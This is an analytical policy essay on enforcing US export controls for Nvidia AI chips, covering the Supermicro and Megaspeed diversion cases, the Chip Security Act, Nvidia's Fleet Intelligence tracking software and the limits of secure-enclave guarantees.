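In a separate case, prosecutors in the Taiwanese city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 who allegedly sold 74 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs to China, according to the news site Domino Theory.

These sales were supposed to pass several checks. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a DIGITIMES report on the indictment, describes a list of approved buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to pass the servers on to sanctioned parties. An order of eight or more servers triggered an on-site inspection. A Taiwanese trading firm, Flying Tiger Tech, reportedly got onto the list and ordered 130 servers, declaring it would install them in Taiwan. Because the order went through a distributor, Supermicro reportedly could not look into the buyer's plans itself.

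An order sixteen times the size of the threshold should have been easy to notice. If the report is right, the way the order was placed kept the manufacturer from scrutinizing the buyer, so the scheme did not depend on fooling an inspector. Anyone relying on the approved list would have seen a buyer in good standing with a signed promise on file.

Chip safeguards have a clearer advantage here than in the American case. The inspection rule applied to a sale, which can go through a middleman, while a duty to report location would apply to the chip no matter who sold it. Late or missing reports would eventually have revealed that 74 servers were missing from Taiwan, though someone would still have had to set the deadline and follow up when it was missed.

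### Where the cases stand

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three charges prosecutors announced in March. He has an agreement with prosecutors, but whether he will cooperate is not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two.

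Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial, originally due in November 2026, is now set for March 2027. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the delay came after a grand jury demanded documents from Supermicro that Liaw's lawyer said could help the defence. Chang remains a fugitive.

Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant, that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, and that it would cooperate. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the accused had deceived the company too. In August, after an internal investigation, Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. Fortune (2026) reports that the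 Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has also demanded documents.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was also investigating Supermicro, and that the company had given only limited cooperation. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

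## Nvidia's assurances about its customer Megaspeed

An inspection can also mislead when all the hardware shown to inspectors is real. In late 2025 Nvidia said publicly that its checks on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had found no sign of chips going to China. Nvidia later said it had already put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said the reason was that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff look into some boxes.

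Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but its joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 announced no charges against the company. Reports from early December still describe the investigation as open.

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore unit in Singapore. The new company committed to buying about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's GPUs within a year. It runs them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents out the computing power.

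### Two timelines

| Date | Events, most of which came out later | What Nvidia said in public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A US official visits a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and reportedly finds chips still in their boxes | – |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | – |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Nothing about the listing |
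| October 2025 | Nvidia hardware is reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and continues to until February 2026 | New site visits have confirmed a small commercial cloud |
| November 2025 | – | Huang says the company has found "no diversion" |
| December 2025 | – | An internal review has found no evidence of diversion |
| November 2026 | Reports of an undercount in Nvidia's sales tally, and of a rack with Blackwell chips in Shanghai | Nvidia discloses the block |
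| 3 December 2026 | – | Huang tells senators that computers with Nvidia chips have reached China illegally, but that he has no proof against Megaspeed |

The New York Times made the 2024 visit public a year later. According to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, officials suspected that the boxed chips might go on to China but had no firm evidence. They shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. The May and June 2025 dates come from the joint statement, which MeriTalk and Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* describe.

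Nvidia and the joint statement date the block to June 2025, but *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Huang gave July. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, dated his order to October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), which is a summary by the committee's Republican majority, not a transcript. If October is right, Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in the same month that it vouched for the company.

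Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's cloud as "small" was odd, given Megaspeed's purchases of around $2 billion. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* recounts a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. If the sites really did look small, the obvious question was where the rest of the hardware had gone.

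### The boxes that stayed closed

Huang's Senate testimony explains how the same inspections could lead Nvidia both to give an assurance about Megaspeed and to stop sales to it. He said that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to substantiate the claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect every box. Teter then stopped sales.

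Computers still in boxes are only a weak sign of smuggling. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators computers often wait weeks or months for installation. A customer who refuses to open the boxes is more worrying. Suppose 5% of customers divert chips, and 40% of diverters but only 2% of honest customers would refuse to open some boxes. A refusal then raises the chance of diversion from 5% to about 51%. With those illustrative odds, a seller would have good reason to stop selling, even without proof. It could still truthfully say it had found no evidence of diversion, but someone who heard only that would put the chance far below 51%.

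Random checks also become unreliable when the customer can refuse some of them. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 boxes and 50 of them are empty. An inspector who opens 20 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing only full ones. If she opens 60, the chance drops to about 4%. But if the customer can choose 50 boxes to keep closed, the inspector can open the other 950 and find nothing wrong.

Inspectors worry less about missing chips when they are used to tolerating large gaps in the count. According to the committee's summary, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Blackwell was then Nvidia's most advanced generation, and a single large rack holds 72 of the chips.

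### Shipments after the block

Nvidia's block list was a safeguard, but it seems to have let hardware through to Megaspeed. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Most of the hardware was listed as containing Blackwell chips.

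Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers, which build them into computers and sell those to companies like Megaspeed, as Forlini explains. An Nvidia block on a customer therefore works only if the server makers know about it, and according to the committee's summary, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told them. A server maker that checked public US blacklists would not have found Megaspeed, because the Commerce Department did not add the company to one until November 2026.

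Nvidia also argues that the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. That would answer the charge that the shipments broke the law, but it would not explain why they continued after Nvidia had decided to stop them. Korea JoongAng Daily says Nvidia has not explained this.

### The rack in Shanghai

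On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, made the system. Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer.

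No public evidence shows that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, although shipping records suggest that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported hardware from a Gigabyte unit. NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* reports that Gigabyte's spokesman also said the Malaysian buyer was not among the seven companies Washington had just blacklisted, which include Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiaries. NewsBricks is a minor outlet, but its account is consistent with the others, because Gigabyte could rule out Megaspeed as the buyer of this rack without discussing other sales. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the system. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025, which was before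 Gigabyte shipped the rack.

The serial numbers came from Chinese financial documents. According to NewsBricks, a local firm had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. A loan document is weaker evidence than a physical inspection of the rack, because a borrower could list a machine it doesn't have. But a borrower has a reason to describe its collateral accurately to a bank, while a smuggler has no such reason to be accurate with an export inspector. Gigabyte matched the numbers to real shipments and said that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai.

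The find weakens Huang's argument that AI servers are too big and heavy to smuggle in large numbers. He had pointed out that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, but freight companies move heavier cargo every day. The find does not prove that his November 2025 statement was false when he made it, because a rack shipped in late 2025 might not yet have reached China.

### What a site visit leaves open

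A site visit can show which working chips were in the building that day. To learn whether any are missing, an inspector has to compare them with a list of what the customer received.

Press reports in November 2026 said that Nvidia's tally of its sales was about 50,000 units too low. In her opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, mocked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's claim to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even a careful count would have missed chips that were never on the list. If a customer receives 1,500 chips but the seller's list shows 1,000, the customer can put 1,000 in racks and send 500 elsewhere, and the inspector's count will match the list.

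Chips can also be moved after the inspector leaves, as the 2,400 in the Malaysian data centre reportedly were, and boxed servers are the easiest to move. A second visit helps only if it is unannounced or the inspector recorded which machines she saw on the first. Otherwise the customer can bring in other machines to match the original count.

An inspector also cannot tell who is using working servers by looking at them, and would need contracts, payment records and network logs to find out. UA.News cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, is Megaspeed's largest customer. UDN points out that renting computing power to Chinese companies from abroad did not necessarily break US law at the time. New rules of November 2026 restrict it. Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders did not cover its customers.

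Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to count its Nvidia chips and show that it complies with export rules, according to PostToday's *Megaspeed ดึงทีมกฎหมายสหรัฐฯ ตรวจสต็อกชิป Nvidia ยันโปร่งใสไร้เอี่ยวจีน* (2026). The count could answer many of the open questions if the lawyers get complete delivery records from the server makers and can open every box. Without those records, they can only report what Megaspeed has now. Because Megaspeed is the lawyers' client, outsiders will also want to see the underlying records.

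### Huang's defence

Senators asked Huang about the "no diversion" remark on 3 December 2026. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he replied that, based on the company's investigations at the time, "we did not believe Megaspeed diverted chips to China", and he insisted that his statements had been truthful. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips to China, but said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

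The defence may be sincere. Huang testified that he learned of the block only "sometime later" and could not recall when, and that he heard the details behind it only in the week of the hearing. If he did not know of the block in November 2025, he was vouching for a customer without knowing that his own lawyer had stopped sales to it. If he did know, he left out the fact that his listeners would most have wanted. They could not have told the difference. (He also had a possible conflict of interest, having acknowledged a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.)

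Nvidia can fairly say that the government did not formally tell it to stop. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia saying that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without such a letter and before any blacklisting. Still, a request for sales records is a strong hint, and officials had reportedly shared their worries after the 2024 visit.

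Lawmakers who questioned Teter say the company had little basis for its assurances. According to Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*, Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, said Teter told them nobody was really in charge of compliance. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a New York Times figure of about three dozen trade compliance staff among Nvidia's 42,000 employees. Nvidia has since created senior compliance posts and a board committee, and now requires customers to use software that tracks chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

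### Who relied on Nvidia's word

The official investigation continued after all of Nvidia's public denials. Commerce opened it in 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 check. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so they now need licences for US exports, and officials will probably refuse them. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that the listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target.

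The listing still came more than two years after the official saw the boxes, and Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. It is not publicly known whether Nvidia's assurances contributed to the delay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

Congress may have relied more on Nvidia's assurances. Warren said that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied against chip export provisions in the previous year's defence bill and had won another year without new restrictions. She is one of his harshest critics, and bills fail for many reasons. But a lawmaker deciding in late 2025 whether tighter controls were justified would have heard from Huang that there was no diversion to stop, and could not have known that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

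## Chip exports that depend on location checks

By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way to tell whether an advanced AI chip sent abroad has ended up in a forbidden country. On 30 November Nvidia announced a similar rule requiring cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use its tracking software. These measures would give export officials far more information about exported chips than they have now, and officials would probably come to rely on it. The harm from a hidden failure would then depend largely on how long it takes someone to find it.

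### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act began in May 2025 with a simple demand. In the original Senate text from the US Congress, Commerce had 180 days to make exporters equip every covered chip with location verification. The Act has since become much more flexible. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that a House sponsor offered for the annual defence bill in June 2026, gives Commerce a year and lets it accept several kinds of evidence:

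- regular inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's approved site;
- regular statements, from a US-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips (a US company must also certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal);
- a timed signal between the chip and a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

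The "attestations" in the bill are statements made by the company, not by the chip, so a shipment could comply with the Act even if its chips never report anything. Commerce may also ask for different evidence in different regions and from different companies. This is sensible, since a well-known American cloud company and a new trading firm pose different risks, but an official who hears that a shipment complies still has to ask what kind of evidence was provided.

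The reporting duty has changed too. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, describes a requirement that chipmakers notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once the company has had reasonable time to check or repair it. This duty would cover missing replies even if nobody suspected diversion, but Commerce could leave it out.

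The Act would require location checks on chips, but the June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch to disable them, geofencing (a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware.

The June text also links these checks to looser export rules. Within 210 days of the Act becoming law, Commerce must send Congress any recommendations for more flexibility about where chips with approved mechanisms may go. It must also estimate the cost of defeating protective methods on a large scale, but not until two years after enactment. Congress could therefore be considering looser controls about 17 months before the estimate is due. Commerce could finish the estimate sooner, and should if it recommends any loosening.

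The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026, the month of the Supermicro charges, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate later added it to its version of the defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people who say the Act changed little in the final negotiations. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

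### Supporters and objectors

Supporters argue that smuggling matters because China cannot yet make equally good chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the Act, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

They also expect the checks to be cheap. According to estimates in Transformer, a firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is far less than the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks in the Supermicro case.

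The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by the Argentine news site Infobae. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives say mandatory tracking would put off foreign buyers, and that trade groups warn Chinese competitors would gain from it.

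Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act and a former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

Whether the checks are untested depends on what they have to do. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a claim that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips. But Alphabet wants to know where its chips are, so its experience is little evidence of how the checks would work on an owner who is trying to cheat, the kind the Act is meant to catch. The association has a point, but it is a better argument for testing the checks before relaxing other controls than for having no checks.

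Cost is a weaker objection. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that timed signals were the cheapest of the permitted options. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. Officials can repeat a cheap check every day, but its low cost also adds to the temptation to cut inspectors.

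The Chip Security Act gives officials no technical means of stopping a diverted chip that they find in a forbidden country. Foster plans to propose a bill in 2027 that would require licences for operating advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, began as a tool for looking after data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as opt-in and customer-installed. It works roughly like this, according to a later engineering post by Nvidia, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* and the manual page *Usage*:

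1. The customer installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server.
2. The customer creates an access token on Nvidia's website and runs a command that enrols the server. The command can include a "compute zone", a label for a group of machines in similar locations.
3. The agent reads telemetry, such as temperature, power use, errors and workload, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the server's settings.
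4. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two newest generations, the agent also collects evidence for attestation, which Nvidia's service checks every day or on demand.
5. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can download a list of its machines.

The customer carries out or controls nearly every step. It can stop the agent with one command and unenrol the server with another. This control is reasonable in a maintenance tool, because operators need to repair and retire machines, but in an export safeguard it means that the company under suspicion runs the equipment that is supposed to expose it.

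Telemetry from older chips is the easiest to fake. Fleet Intelligence also supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and two earlier designs, but without attestation. Their telemetry comes from software on a machine that the owner controls, so a determined owner could write a program that reports believable temperatures for a chip that has been moved elsewhere. On newer chips, the owner would also have to get past the signature.

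Nvidia has not said which method it will use to establish location in government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A compute zone shows where the customer says its machines are, so it is no better evidence than a location declared on an export form. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* mentions earlier reports that Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from network delays. Such an estimate would be much stronger evidence than a compute zone if the chip signed its replies.

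Customers can now get the list of machines as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature should show that nobody has altered the list since Nvidia's service produced it. An auditor would still need to check the list against delivery records, and should ask for the complete list, because customers can filter their reports by zone or tag.

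Auditors would also have to allow for ordinary bugs. Nvidia has since corrected one that showed duplicate serial numbers for some of its GB200 chips. An export officer might have taken the duplicates as a sign that a decoy was answering location checks in place of a stolen chip.

### Chips outside the system

Until recently, an operator could decline to use Fleet Intelligence, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. The 30 November rule covers "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US, though CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says that it will apply to "some" of them. TecnoAndroid found no timetable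 in the announcement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for non-compliance.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many chips the rule is meant to cover. For comparison, a single campus the cloud company Firmus is building in Batam, Indonesia, could hold up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*.

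The 100,000 chips are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Most of their owners presumably joined while the software was voluntary, and smugglers had good reason not to. Even if all 100,000 were in the right place, officials would learn mostly about cooperative customers.

### When a chip falls silent

A server that stops reporting stays in the inventory of Nvidia's service, with the time of its last report. The customer can ask for alerts about its machines and can also mute those alerts. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, so it may not be monitoring the servers itself. Nvidia has not announced what it or BIS would do if a chip stopped reporting.

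Most servers that stop replying will do so for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown, a lost network connection or a repair. How long a server stays silent distinguishes these cases from smuggling better than any single missed reply. Suppose that 10,000 servers are reporting, and that in one month 200 of them fall silent for innocent reasons while smugglers remove another 10. Of the 200, 90% are back within a week and 99% within a month, while none of the smuggled servers return.

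On the first day, a silent server has about a 5% chance of having been smuggled (10 in 210). The chance rises to 33% after a week (10 in 30) and 83% after a month (10 in 12). These figures are illustrative, but Nvidia could easily collect real ones by measuring how long its trusted customers' servers usually stay silent. It could also look at which chips go silent together. If 72 chips in one rack stop reporting at once while the neighbouring racks continue, a network failure is less likely.

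This method fails if smugglers can secretly keep the 10 stolen servers reporting, for example with a stolen key or a decoy. The only servers that stop reporting are then ones that were not stolen. An official who visits the 20 that are still not reporting after a week finds only faulty equipment, and may conclude that the system is working well.

### Who is using the chips

Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad instead of smuggling them, and in November 2026 BIS introduced a rule against this. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. On 17 November, Commerce announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The remote-access rules took effect on 19 November, according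 to TecnoAndroid.

The rule relies on control over chip shipments. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over chip rentals, and Nvidia says it supports legislation that would do this.

Location checks do little to enforce the rule. In an example from Trading Center, an operator rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives somebody else access to it, but the location report stays the same. Fleet Intelligence telemetry could show that the server is busy, but not who is paying for the work. To keep track, BIS would need new contracts and access logs whenever the customers changed. A licence decision based on the customers a data centre had on the day of shipment could be out of date within a month.

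### The cost of finding out late

Suppose smugglers find a secret way round the location check and use it to divert 20,000 chips a year, each of which runs for five years. If officials discover the break after three years, smugglers will have diverted 60,000 chips, which will provide 300,000 chip-years of computing. Discovery after three months would limit the loss to 5,000 chips, or 25,000 chip-years.

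Rented chips are different because the operator can cut off access as soon as someone discovers the deception. Suppose a barred company uses false names to rent chips abroad, adding 20,000 each year. After three years it has rented 60,000 chips for an average of only a year and a half each, or 90,000 chip-years.

| Time until discovery | Chips diverted or rented | Loss if smuggled (chip-years) | Loss if rented (chip-years) |
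|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5,000 | 25,000 | 625 |
| 1 year | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 years | 60,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 |

Most of the loss from smuggled chips comes after they are discovered, because they keep working and nobody can recall them. This is the main appeal of chips that can be switched off. Either way, the company keeps any AI model it has already trained.

These totals overstate the harm from relying on location checks, because some of the chips would have reached China under the old controls anyway. Still, how long a break lasts can determine whether relying on the checks was a good idea. If the harm from a three-month break equals the benefit of a sound safeguard, relying on the checks is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break is below 50%. If breaks last three years, the harm is twelve times as large and the threshold falls to about 8%.

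Officials also have to act on what they discover. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed about 26 months after an official saw boxed chips in its data centre. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any, but if 20,000 chips a year were being diverted, a delay of that length would mean losing about 217,000 chip-years.

### Terms that limit the loss

Commerce could limit the damage from a hidden break by releasing chips in batches. Suppose it releases 5,000 chips every quarter, and inspectors check each batch without using the location reports before the next one ships. If the buyer diverts every chip and each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it, the buyer receives two batches on average before shipments stop.

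| Batch | Chance that a check notices | Average loss (chips) | Average loss (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a year | 50% | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 5,000 a quarter | 50% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 a quarter | 20% | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| 5,000 a quarter | 0% | No limit | 100,000 for every year it continues |

In the bottom row, the only check is a location report that the buyer can forge, so every batch passes and dividing the shipments achieves nothing. Each renewal therefore needs fresh evidence from outside the safeguard, such as a visit to racks that the inspector chooses. The evidence should also vary between renewals, because a buyer who has fooled an inspector with one trick will probably try it again.

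These delays would hurt honest customers. At 5,000 chips a quarter, Firmus would need eight and a half years to fill its campus in Batam, and the first chips would be obsolete by then. Commerce would have to allow larger batches for large projects and accept a larger possible loss. It should be wary of increasing batch sizes just because earlier batches went well, since a patient smuggler could follow the rules until the largest batch arrived. The last batch needs particular care because a buyer who smuggles it has no future batch to lose.

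Renewal also requires good records. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, and the user guide describes a settings page where customers can change this. An investigator who discovers a break after three years would want to know when certain chips first behaved oddly, but by then most of the record might be gone. BIS could avoid this by keeping its own copy. The June text of the Chip Security Act would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of exported chips with their locations and users.

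A rough calculation suggests that keeping inspectors can be worth the expense. Suppose a chip-year is worth $10,000, and a team of inspectors costs $20 million a year and would cut the time it takes to discover a break from three years to three months. Over three years the team costs $60 million. If there is a break, the team prevents the loss of 275,000 chip-years, worth $2.75 billion. On these invented figures, the team pays for itself if the chance of a break during that time is more than about 2%. Nvidia says it will visit customers' sites after delivery as well as use the software.

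Informants could also shorten the delay, and a forged location report would not stop them from talking. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval at that time.

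Finally, the export licence could state what happens when a chip stops reporting. For example, the customer might have to explain any gap that lasts a week. After a month, BIS would visit the site, hold the next batch, and count any chip the customer could not produce as diverted. With the figures used earlier, a visit after one month would reveal a smuggled server five times out of six, so few visits would be wasted. The customer would also need to show BIS the remains of any chip it claimed to have scrapped, because otherwise customers would routinely claim that missing chips had broken.

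BIS is better placed than Nvidia to enforce such terms. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds a minimum revenue in return for a share of what they earn above a threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*, and Firmus is one of its first partners. If a partner's chips stopped reporting their locations and Nvidia stopped deliveries, Nvidia would lose sales. It might also lose part of its share of the partner's revenue and have to make up the partner's shortfall.

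## What vendors and certifiers mean by "trusted"

An export official who accepts a signed location report is trusting that the chip's owner cannot forge it. The official is usually relying on the vendor's security claims, sometimes backed by a testing laboratory's certificate. Those claims can be accurate and still mislead, because vendors and laboratories consider only particular attackers, who often don't include the machine's owner.

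### The hospital and the export official

Chipmakers developed much of this technology for people who rent computers. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor that lets customers run software on someone else's machine without the operator being able to read their data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data.

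Suppose a hospital rents a server to analyse patient records. It worries about malware, other customers and a curious administrator, but has less reason to fear that the cloud company will take the server apart, since the company would lose customers if anyone found out. A chipmaker can reasonably tell the hospital that its records are safe and rely on the data centre's guards to prevent physical attacks. But an official who suspects the company that owns the server can't rely on those guards, because they work for that company.

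In Nvidia's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) lists the threats that the H100's protections are meant to cover, including software attacks, replayed messages and "basic" physical attacks. He excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service, such as an operator cutting the GPU's power or the customer's network connection. Even the ordinary exclusion of denial of service matters to an export official. A customer such as a hospital would complain about an outage, but an owner who has smuggled a chip may want it to stop communicating.

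The GPU's protection also depends on another company's product. Nertney leaves the protection of data in the host computer's memory to the maker of the main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, still require an Intel or AMD processor with suitable protections. Intel, however, has a narrower view than Nvidia of which attacks it must stop. In its October notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel wrote that new research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for certain physical attacks. Nvidia's description of a basic physical attack seems to include the kind that Intel excludes. Someone who had read only Nvidia's paper could have thought that the whole system protected against such attacks.

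Intel issued the notice in reply to researchers who had obtained valid attestations from machines still rated fully up to date, and whose findings also affected Nvidia's GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. "Up to date" means that a machine has the current security fixes, but an official could easily misread it as meaning that nobody has tampered with the machine.

### How the exclusions get lost

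Most people who rely on an enclave read a cloud company's or app developer's description of it instead of its threat model, and that description often leaves out the exceptions. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), an Ars Technica report, found more than a dozen organisations giving assurances that its reporter considered "confusing, misleading, or false". The report quotes Moore, a security veteran, who was surprised that Intel and AMD could exclude physical access from their threat models "when it's the entire point".

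Such a claim could become exaggerated before it reaches an export official. A chipmaker might write that its enclave protects data from the operator's software. A cloud company shortens this to "not even we can see your data". A policy analyst infers that GPUs can already prove what they are running, and the official is then briefed that they are tamper-proof. Nobody has lied, but the official has been told to expect protection that the chipmaker expressly declined to offer.

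Schneier shares Moore's complaint and thinks enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. Rob Stubbs disagreed in a comment on Schneier's post. He argued that the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious code and proof of what software is running, and that full physical protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in specialised security modules. Stubbs's view is reasonable for a hospital with a reliable cloud provider. But an official dealing with a suspected smuggler needs the protection Schneier expected, and should not assume a product provides it just because it uses an enclave.

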